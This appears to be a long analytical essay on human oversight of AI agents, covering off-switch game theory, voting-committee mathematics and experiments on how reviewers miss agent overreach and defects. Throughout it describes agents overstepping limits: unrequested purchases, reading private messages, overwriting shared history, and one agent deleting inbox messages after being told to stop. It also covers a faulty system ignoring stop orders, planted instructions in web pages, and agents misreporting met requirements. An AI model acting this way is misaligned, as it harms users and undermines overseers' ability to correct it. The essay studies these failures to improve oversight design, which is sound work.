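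Carey's main example is a programming error. An action is worth 2 to people with one set of preferences and −50 to people with another, and the two groups are equally common. A safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the system counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty system takes the action even if the person orders it to stop. This harms the person in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

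The off-switch theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that the system reasons correctly about what the person might want. The faulty system is certain of something false, so the person's order to stop can't change its estimate. Carey shows that if engineers hard-code the system to always obey the stop command, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the system can avoid the situations in which the button works. He recommends a small, simple stop module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the software is faulty. The same argument supports enforcing approvals outside the AI model.

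### Systems that do know more

A system may also know things that the reviewer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old or new version, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values:

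| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by allowing the code on the new version and refusing it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code does little damage when it fails. So a helpful system can have a reason to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

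Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can lead the assistant to ask for approval less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant does best by always asking. If she can see the whole number, the best result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. A drop in approval requests therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight has got worse.

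These results still assume that the AI loses nothing by asking, that the game has one round, and that the AI and the person want the same thing. Garber and colleagues add that the values in such a model may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an AI that bypasses her to maximise those values could be a cause for concern.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. Suppose a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it if asked. The robot's sensors have found the damaged bracket, but asking carries a penalty of 100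 and wouldn't change her answer, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack will probably fall into the aisle.

The operator's mistake is to ignore the information in the robot's request. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she should stop the grab whenever it asks. Tong calculates that this would earn 96 more on average than letting the robot always act. An assistant that asks Ana about every carton of milk loses this advantage, because a prompt no longer indicates that anything is unusual.

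### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group that votes could replace individual reviewers. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority will choose the correct one of two possible answers. He assumed that each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows if p is above one half, but falls if p is below one half.

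For a committee of seven whose members are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least four members are. The probability is

35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.87.

The numbers 35, 21 and 7 are how many ways exactly four, five or six of the seven members can be right. With 21 members, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But if each of the seven were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 29% of the time.

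A committee can therefore be worth consulting even when no single member would be. When 90% of proposals were good, a reviewer had to err less than 18% of the time to be useful. Each member errs 30% of the time, but the majority of seven errs only 13% of the time. Consulting the committee would then give an average payoff of 7.6 per decision, compared with 7 for acting without review, not counting the members' time.

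The theorem doesn't establish whether p is above one half for any real committee. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold without evidence of the voters' competence or some way to give competent voters more weight. An oversight committee could collect such evidence by recording each member's predictions and checking them later.

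A simple majority is also not always the best rule. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that it makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If 90% of proposals are good and the seven members vote four to three to refuse one, that proposal still has a 79% chance of being good. It is more likely bad than good only if at least five members vote against it.

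### Shared mistakes

Members of a committee read the same reports and listen to each other. Suppose that half the time all seven share one judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 79% of the time, about as often as three independent members would be. Adding members could not raise this above 85%. With an error rate of 21%, consulting the committee about the system whose proposals are 90% good is worse than letting the system act.

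When members' votes are positively correlated, a committee's vote share varies as much as that of a smaller committee of independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the size of that smaller committee as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of members and γ is the correlation between two members' votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

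*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that committees with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation can still differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Suppose 54% of cases are easy and every member gets them right, while the rest are hard and each member has only a 35% chance of getting them right. Each member is still right 70% of the time, and the correlation is 0.5, as in the previous example. But the majority is right only 63% of the time, less often than a single member. This could easily happen to a committee overseeing an AI, because when the usual reports conceal a harm, they will mislead most members at once.

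A dominant member can have a similar effect. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) calculates how much influence an opinion leader can have before the jury theorem stops holding. If members are right 70% of the time on their own, the theorem still holds for a large committee when each member copies the leader up to about 29% of the time, even if the leader is always wrong. Above that rate, the majority will usually vote with a leader who is wrong.

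Having members vote independently before any discussion would limit this kind of influence, but it wouldn't help if they had all read the same misleading report. A committee could give some members raw logs instead of the company's summary, or choose members who tend to make opposite mistakes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* cites a result by Ladha that opposing errors between groups can make a majority more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed.

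### Majority or unanimity

A committee worried about dangerous actions could require more votes to approve them. For seven members who are each right 70% of the time, the results are:

| Votes needed to approve | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Bad actions approved if members share a judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 21% |
| 5 | 65% | 2.9% | 16% |
| 6 | 33% | 0.4% | 15% |
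| 7 | 8% | 0.02% | 15% |

If members vote independently, requiring unanimity blocks almost all bad actions, but also 92% of good ones. If 60% of proposals are good and each good one provides 10 units of benefit, unanimity beats a simple majority only when a bad action does more than about 94 units of harm. Requiring five votes is a compromise between the two rules.

Shared judgement removes most of this protection. Under unanimity, it raises the share of bad actions approved from 0.02% to 15%, because any voting rule approves a bad action that all seven members mistake for a good one. A committee that relies on unanimity for safety therefore needs independent members even more than one that decides by majority.

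The outcome also depends on whether the votes are needed to approve a feature or to stop it. If the committee must be unanimous to stop a harmful feature, independent members will stop it only 8% of the time. Requiring unanimity to approve features would block nearly all of them, yet a company could describe either rule as "decisions require consensus".

A high threshold is hard to meet even with good judges. With 20 members, the LessWrong panel's threshold of more than 90% requires at least 19 votes. If each member independently recognises good behaviour 95% of the time, the panel will penalise a well-behaved AI in about one in four rounds.

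### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat a reviewer's error rate as fixed, but fatigue can raise it. Suppose Ana errs 10% of the time when she gets five requests a day and 25% when she gets 50. For the system with 90% good proposals, and ignoring delay, asking her yields an average gain of 0.9 per request at five requests a day and an average loss of 0.75 at 50. Each extra prompt can make her worse at answering the others, so an operator can't judge whether a prompt is worthwhile in isolation. Experiments with reviewers give rough estimates of real error rates.

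Models with a constant penalty for delay also understate the effect of deadlines. If a fare expires at noon and Ana approves the purchase at one, her approval is worth nothing. When 90% of proposals are good and the system treats silence as refusal, even a perfect reviewer is worse than no reviewer if she misses the deadline on more than 22% of requests. How often she misses deadlines depends on the number of requests and the staff available to answer them.

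The off-switch game uses one value of U for one person, and the jury theorem assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer. If the question is factual, such as whether a feature signs up more than one buyer in 2,000 for an unwanted subscription, a committee can improve its chances of finding the answer by adding independent members. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how many unwanted subscriptions are acceptable if everyone else saves time. That question has no correct answer, so if the committee splits four to three on it, the result depends on who appointed the members.

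## Experiments with people reviewing AI agents

Whether Ana's review of a purchase is worth her time depends on how often she judges wrongly. The models used an assumed error rate, but since 2025 several research groups have measured how often reviewers err. They gave people an AI agent to supervise, put errors or overreach into its work, and counted how many of these the people stopped.

Earlier research on simpler systems was discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then legitimize faulty algorithms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments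 in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Many of those systems only advised a person, who made the decision. An agent proposes its own actions, so its reviewer also has to judge whether anyone asked for them.

### Three ways of asking for approval

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software jobs supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. There were three groups:

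- 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
- 44 people had help from a screening model, which let eight actions run and sent ten to the person. They blocked 53.9%.
- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked about 40%.

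In this test, the screening model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but people approved nearly half of them. People who used the model spent 120 seconds on their decisions, compared with 142 seconds for those who judged every action and 129 for those who wrote rules.

We can also repeat the off-switch calculation with the error rates from Yan's figures. People who judged every action let through 40% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Suppose again that a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20. If 90% of proposals are good, review yields an average of about 7.7 per proposal, compared with 7 without review, so a delay that reduced the average by 1 would cancel the gain. If 99% are good, the average is 9.2 with review and 9.7 without it.

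### Why people's own rules did worst

A standing "never" rule still protects when its author is tired, but only 16 of the 140 rules were of this kind. Another 114 were "ask" rules, and 10 were "allow" rules.

The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the people who had written them, and they approved 133, or 66.8%. The people who judged every action approved only 40.3% of the same kinds of overreach. The rule-writers were more permissive about all seven actions, as these approval rates show:

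| Overreach action | Judged every action | Had a screening model | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
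| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. People who wrote "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about bank transactions, so those who did get one were probably more relaxed about private information. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every "never" counts as a refusal, the rule-writers let through 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for the people who judged every action. The experiment doesn't show what causes the rest. Perhaps people who have just written a cautious rule feel that they have already been careful.

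Some approvals also conflicted with what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later received a prompt because of an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of those actions. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have interfered with any of them, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

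Yan suggests that products show users which actions an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and how often. The software could also propose narrower rules based on past answers. If Ana always approves messages to her sister, it could offer to send those automatically and keep asking about new recipients. The experiment did not test either idea.

Rules also need software to decide which actions they cover. Yan built a prototype and tested it without the participants. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that share to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a needless prompt or block from 4% to 7%.

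### How far to trust the comparison

No participant risked losing money or emails, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to that of the others. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group still did worst, though only 16 of them were in that group.

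In the full sample, after statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than those with a screening model. Yan corrected for the number of tests, since running several makes a fluke more likely. The first gap remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the second did not (p = 0.068). Standing rules may well be worse than a screening model, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

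Yan also counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant welcomed it. That seems too strict for the phone call to the airport, which most people approved. Excluding the call, the three groups would have blocked roughly 68%, 60% and 45% of the overreaching actions, so their order would be the same.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Yan's assistant described its overreach in plain words, but websites often hide what they are doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people deal with "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of 22 participants did 16 tasks on websites that each contained one dark pattern. They did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could pause the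 recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

People avoided the 16 tricks 72% of the time on average when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. Supervision improved the result for ten tricks, worsened it for two, and made no difference for the four that everyone avoided in both conditions. The paper's text claims an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which matches its figures only if the four ties count as improvements.

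Some gains were large. When a site slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of people avoided paying for it when acting alone, and 100% did when supervising an agent. For a pre-ticked box that shared their data, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But when a site disguised relevant information, as the filter shop might do with its later payments, avoidance rose only from 20% to 33%.

The agent was partly responsible for the supervisors' success. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Human supervisors later did worst on those five: between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided each one, compared with at least 90% for each of the other 11. An agent that asks at the right moments leaves the hardest decisions to its user, so the user's success rate can be low even when the agent behaves well.

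Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected their data but left the task unfinished, and it counts as a success in the avoidance rate.

People also noticed manipulation less often when supervising the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention away from the page.

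The study split 22 participants between two conditions, so each rate is based on about 11 people. One or two of them could account for the fall from 40% to 25% for sites that misleadingly pushed visitors to register an account. A recording also can't respond to a correction, so the study tested whether people would stop an agent but not whether they could redirect it.

### Missed errors and high confidence

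Reviewers also have to judge finished work, where the error may not be visible in any single action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, with a comment that revealed the problem. In the other two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

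Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They rarely failed through idleness, since they did some checking beyond the automatic test in 65 of the 71 cases. But they examined something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 cases, and their checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and repaired it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes.

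One defect was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. In five cases across the study, someone produced evidence of this kind and misread it.

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. An operator who ordered a second review only when the first reviewer reported doubt would therefore miss most of the errors.

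People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were mainly useful when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always claims to be thorough isn't necessarily a better reviewer. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one in *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which 70.1% of software practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions.

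Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw similar misses in everyday tasks. In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system that asks before consequential actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. This happened six times, and the three participants who noticed it still got the wrong answer. Another participant used the system to order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items but the basket contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

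### Explanations and clearer records

If people miss errors because an agent's log is long and tedious, a better display might help. In the second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were right, using three displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written summary with links to screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements and of the assumptions the agent had made

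When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. People also took longest with the checklist, averaging 525 seconds per task, compared with about 390 with each of the others. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks.

The flowchart's failure illustrates how a summary of sensible steps can hide a mistake in one of them, such as a misread price. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Ana's assistant could truthfully report that it compared three shops, picked the lowest price and checked that the filter fits her fridge, which would reassure her without mentioning a subscription.

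For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

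The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. The checklist thus saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers, and it made them more confident in their mistakes. With 12 participants, the real effects could be much larger or smaller.

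The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked the requirement as met. Schulman's proposed quiz has the same weakness. The display could address this by taking facts, such as the total Ana will pay over a year, from the shop's own page.

### Reviewing plans and adding friction

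Plan review is meant to prevent bad actions from arising. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies. The choice of strategy affected how many problems people encountered more reliably than how well they dealt with them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people who had reviewed a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that were visible.

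This supports approving a plan for a trip or a building project, as Drexler suggests, provided that something else catches errors that arise during execution. Participants intervened when they could tell that judgement was needed. If the plan is to "order the cheapest suitable filter", Ana can't tell from it that the cheapest one comes with a subscription, because the assistant finds this out only when it reaches the shop. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research in which taking part in planning did not help people trust an agent to the right degree.

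In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants described how they would prevent further failures after an agent had failed at a task they delegated. The most common suggestion was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of proposals. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest tighter permissions, while people who had experienced it leaned towards new instructions or more checking by hand. New instructions are quick to write, but the agent may not follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

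Friction means deliberately making approval slower or harder, for instance by having Ana type the yearly cost before she can buy the filter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance on AI in decision-making. It is much less clear whether they work for someone who approves an agent's actions all day, and none of the agent experiments described here tested them directly.

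Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they recognised the defect, they also spent more of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This is only indirect evidence that taking longer helps people find defects, because finding one creates extra work and some of the additional minutes probably came after the discovery. A compulsory 30-second wait before each approval could annoy people without making them more attentive.

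Friction is more likely to help if the person has to provide a fact that reveals the problem, as Ana would by typing the yearly cost. But typing the cost wouldn't help her notice that a filter doesn't fit her fridge, and a designer can't add a question for every possible mistake.

### Planted test cases

An operator could also occasionally insert a fake bad action into the approval channel, see whether the reviewer refuses it, and tell her the result. The software would have to block fake actions even if the reviewer approved them. The closest evidence again comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. After the first three tasks, they showed participants how their code had actually performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

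In the second round, participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task said the failure made them suspect a trap and look harder. Average confidence on tasks with a hidden defect barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the feedback seems to have improved participants' checking but not their sense of how often they were wrong. However, the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so participants may have improved simply because they had practised with the tool.

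Any boost may also fade quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The second group contained only six people, and one more success would have doubled its rate to 18%. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well on hidden defects before and after seeing a visible failure. Rapid fading is plausible, but these numbers are too weak to base a testing schedule on. If the boost does fade this quickly, one planted case a month would do little for attention during the rest of the month.

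Planted cases would still be useful for measurement, because the operator knows the right answers and doesn't have to rely on reviewers' confidence. Judging one reviewer takes many cases. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20, her true miss rate could be from about 19% to 64%. Across a team of 50 reviewers, the same test would give 1,000 answers and a fairly precise average. The cases would only measure how well people spot problems that someone had thought to plant. A committee that had never heard of the subscription trick wouldn't know to plant it, so it wouldn't learn from the test that its reviewers miss it.

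### Experts and long service

Most participants in these studies were not experts in what they reviewed, but knowledge of the subject seems to help. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the field, such as accounting or medicine, rather than for how much they use agents. However, there were only seven advanced programmers, and even they left 43% of the defects unfixed.

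*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three real X-ray experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. Mistakes by others that the person caught made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer who makes a modest share of the catches may therefore still be valuable if the agents would have missed those errors. But the figures cover only errors that somebody found, so they can't be used to calculate anyone's miss rate.

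Experts also do much of their oversight before an approval prompt appears. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. An experiment that begins with a prompt or a finished answer leaves out the first two steps, so it may underrate people who prevent errors by choosing the right tasks to delegate.

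Short experiments also contain a far higher share of bad cases than a working reviewer would see. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. Four of the six programming tasks contained faulty code, half the answers in the third display study were wrong, and every website in Tang and colleagues' study contained a trick. In the earlier screening-model example, only about 3% of the purchases that reached a person were harmful. A reviewer who finds one problem a month may stop looking, because they have less reason to continue than a participant who finds one every few minutes.

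No one in these studies had time to settle into a routine either. Yan's busiest participants answered 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers, who also knew they were taking part in a test, did markedly worse after 50. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* tended to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grew, which could take weeks. Measuring approval rates in real products and any loss of skill over the years requires records of long use.

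Real stakes might make people more careful. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get a more thorough check. A participant who approves a simulated $25 lounge pass might refuse to charge one to her own credit card. But if she were late for a real flight, she might approve the purchase without reading the request.

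## Approval channels in daily use

The participants in those experiments had not been answering prompts for long periods. Companies whose products request approval record how people answer over months of real work, and some have published figures. Anthropic has released several sets of figures on Claude Code, its coding agent, and Waymo has described a day when its driverless taxis sent questions faster than its staff could answer them.

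### What a 93% approval rate means

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reports in its engineering account of the product that users accept 93% of these prompts. That August, it published a newer figure of 97%. The company doesn't say whether it counted both the same way, so the rise may not be real.

A high approval rate alone can't show that users click by reflex, because most requests may deserve approval, though Anthropic thinks a rate of 97% suggests that many do. Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 prompts, 60 of them for actions that go too far, and each approves 93%. One reads carefully and refuses 54 of the 60, plus 16 harmless actions by mistake. The other reads nothing and refuses 70 at random, which stops only about four of the 60.

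Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be right, but users who pay close attention to both could easily reject them at these rates. A plan contains many choices, and a user may dislike any one of them, while a single command may only list the files in a folder.

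Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched off all the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Some of these people may have been working in an isolated copy of their project, where a mistake does little harm, but approval rates still cover only the prompts that people see.

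### Letting a screening model answer

Anthropic's auto mode has a screening model judge the riskier commands in the user's place. The model treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The model makes a quick first pass and then reconsiders whatever it flagged. A separate program scans the web pages and files the agent reads for planted instructions, such as a hidden line telling it to send passwords to a stranger, and warns the agent about any it finds.

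Anthropic tested the screening model on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Quick pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from employees' real work | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If a programmer's agent runs 500 screened commands a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about two needless blocks a day. Most of these would cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

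In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. A screening model would face the same difficulty with Ana's filter, because it would have to decide whether her request for a purchase covered a subscription.

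The 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the overreach that people overlook is also harder for a model to spot, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

In its engineering account, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who read each one carefully. By August, the company had made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, citing the test in which the screening model blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands and paid testers blocked 13.6%. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

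Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions is an advantage, but the company didn't assign people to the two modes. If programmers kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approvals reduced it.

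The percentages also leave out how many sessions the software flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the software flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 5,000 in auto mode. At the published rates, 63 and 120 of these would have been harmful, respectively, so auto mode would have done more harm. Auto mode may well have done less harm in reality, but readers would need the share of all sessions that were harmful in each mode to know.

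### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people's habits differ with experience. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

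One interpretation is that as users gain experience, they shift from approving the agent's actions to intervening. They know the signs of trouble and step in when they see them, instead of checking every file the agent opens. A manager supervises an employee in much the same way after a year of working together. On this view, the approvals users no longer give were mostly a waste of time, and their additional interruptions are better aimed.

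When users turn on automatic approval, they may interrupt the assistant more often yet stop fewer bad actions. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, and has little need to interrupt. Suppose Ana refuses five bad purchases a month at the prompt. After she turns on automatic approval, she catches two a month while the assistant is making them. Her interruptions have risen from zero to two, but she now stops two bad purchases instead of five.

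The figures fit both accounts. They don't show how many bad actions the two groups of users faced or how many got through. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from users moving away from the default setting, manual approval, because they prefer the AI to work more independently.

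Many interruptions of AI agents had nothing to do with preventing harm. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally. A rise in total interruptions could therefore come from impatience.

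The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. The Decoder reports that it does this more often than people interrupt it on complex tasks, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for a password or other access. These are mostly questions an agent needs answered to finish the job. Such stops could still be a useful second safeguard, since an agent that recognises its own uncertainty can ask for help when its user isn't watching. But an agent that has misunderstood the job and isn't uncertain won't ask, so a high rate of questions doesn't establish that it asks before its worst mistakes.

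Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people intervened less partly because they had less to correct. However, an agent can succeed at a task and still overstep its bounds, for example by deleting something while fixing a fault.

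The choice between permission and intervention matters more when an action is hard to undo. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, lets a programmer undo a bad edit an hour later. If Ana interrupts her assistant after it has paid a stranger, she is too late. A habit that developed among programmers could therefore be reasonable for them but a poor guide for using a shopping assistant.

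### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble indirectly, for instance when a job took unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't fix the problem, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

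These developers had moved much of their effort to the beginning and end of the job. They also split the work into small pieces, which made live supervision less necessary. Dhanorkar and Passi suggest that this is why the developers did so little of it. People who give an agent a whole afternoon's work might need to watch it more closely.

The final check was often quick. Dhanorkar and Passi describe four shortcuts:

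- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating code that passes its tests as correct
- skimming the output for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects the developer doesn't know well.

Each of these saves time and often works, but each has a predictable weakness. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what someone thought to test. Users who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check it least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

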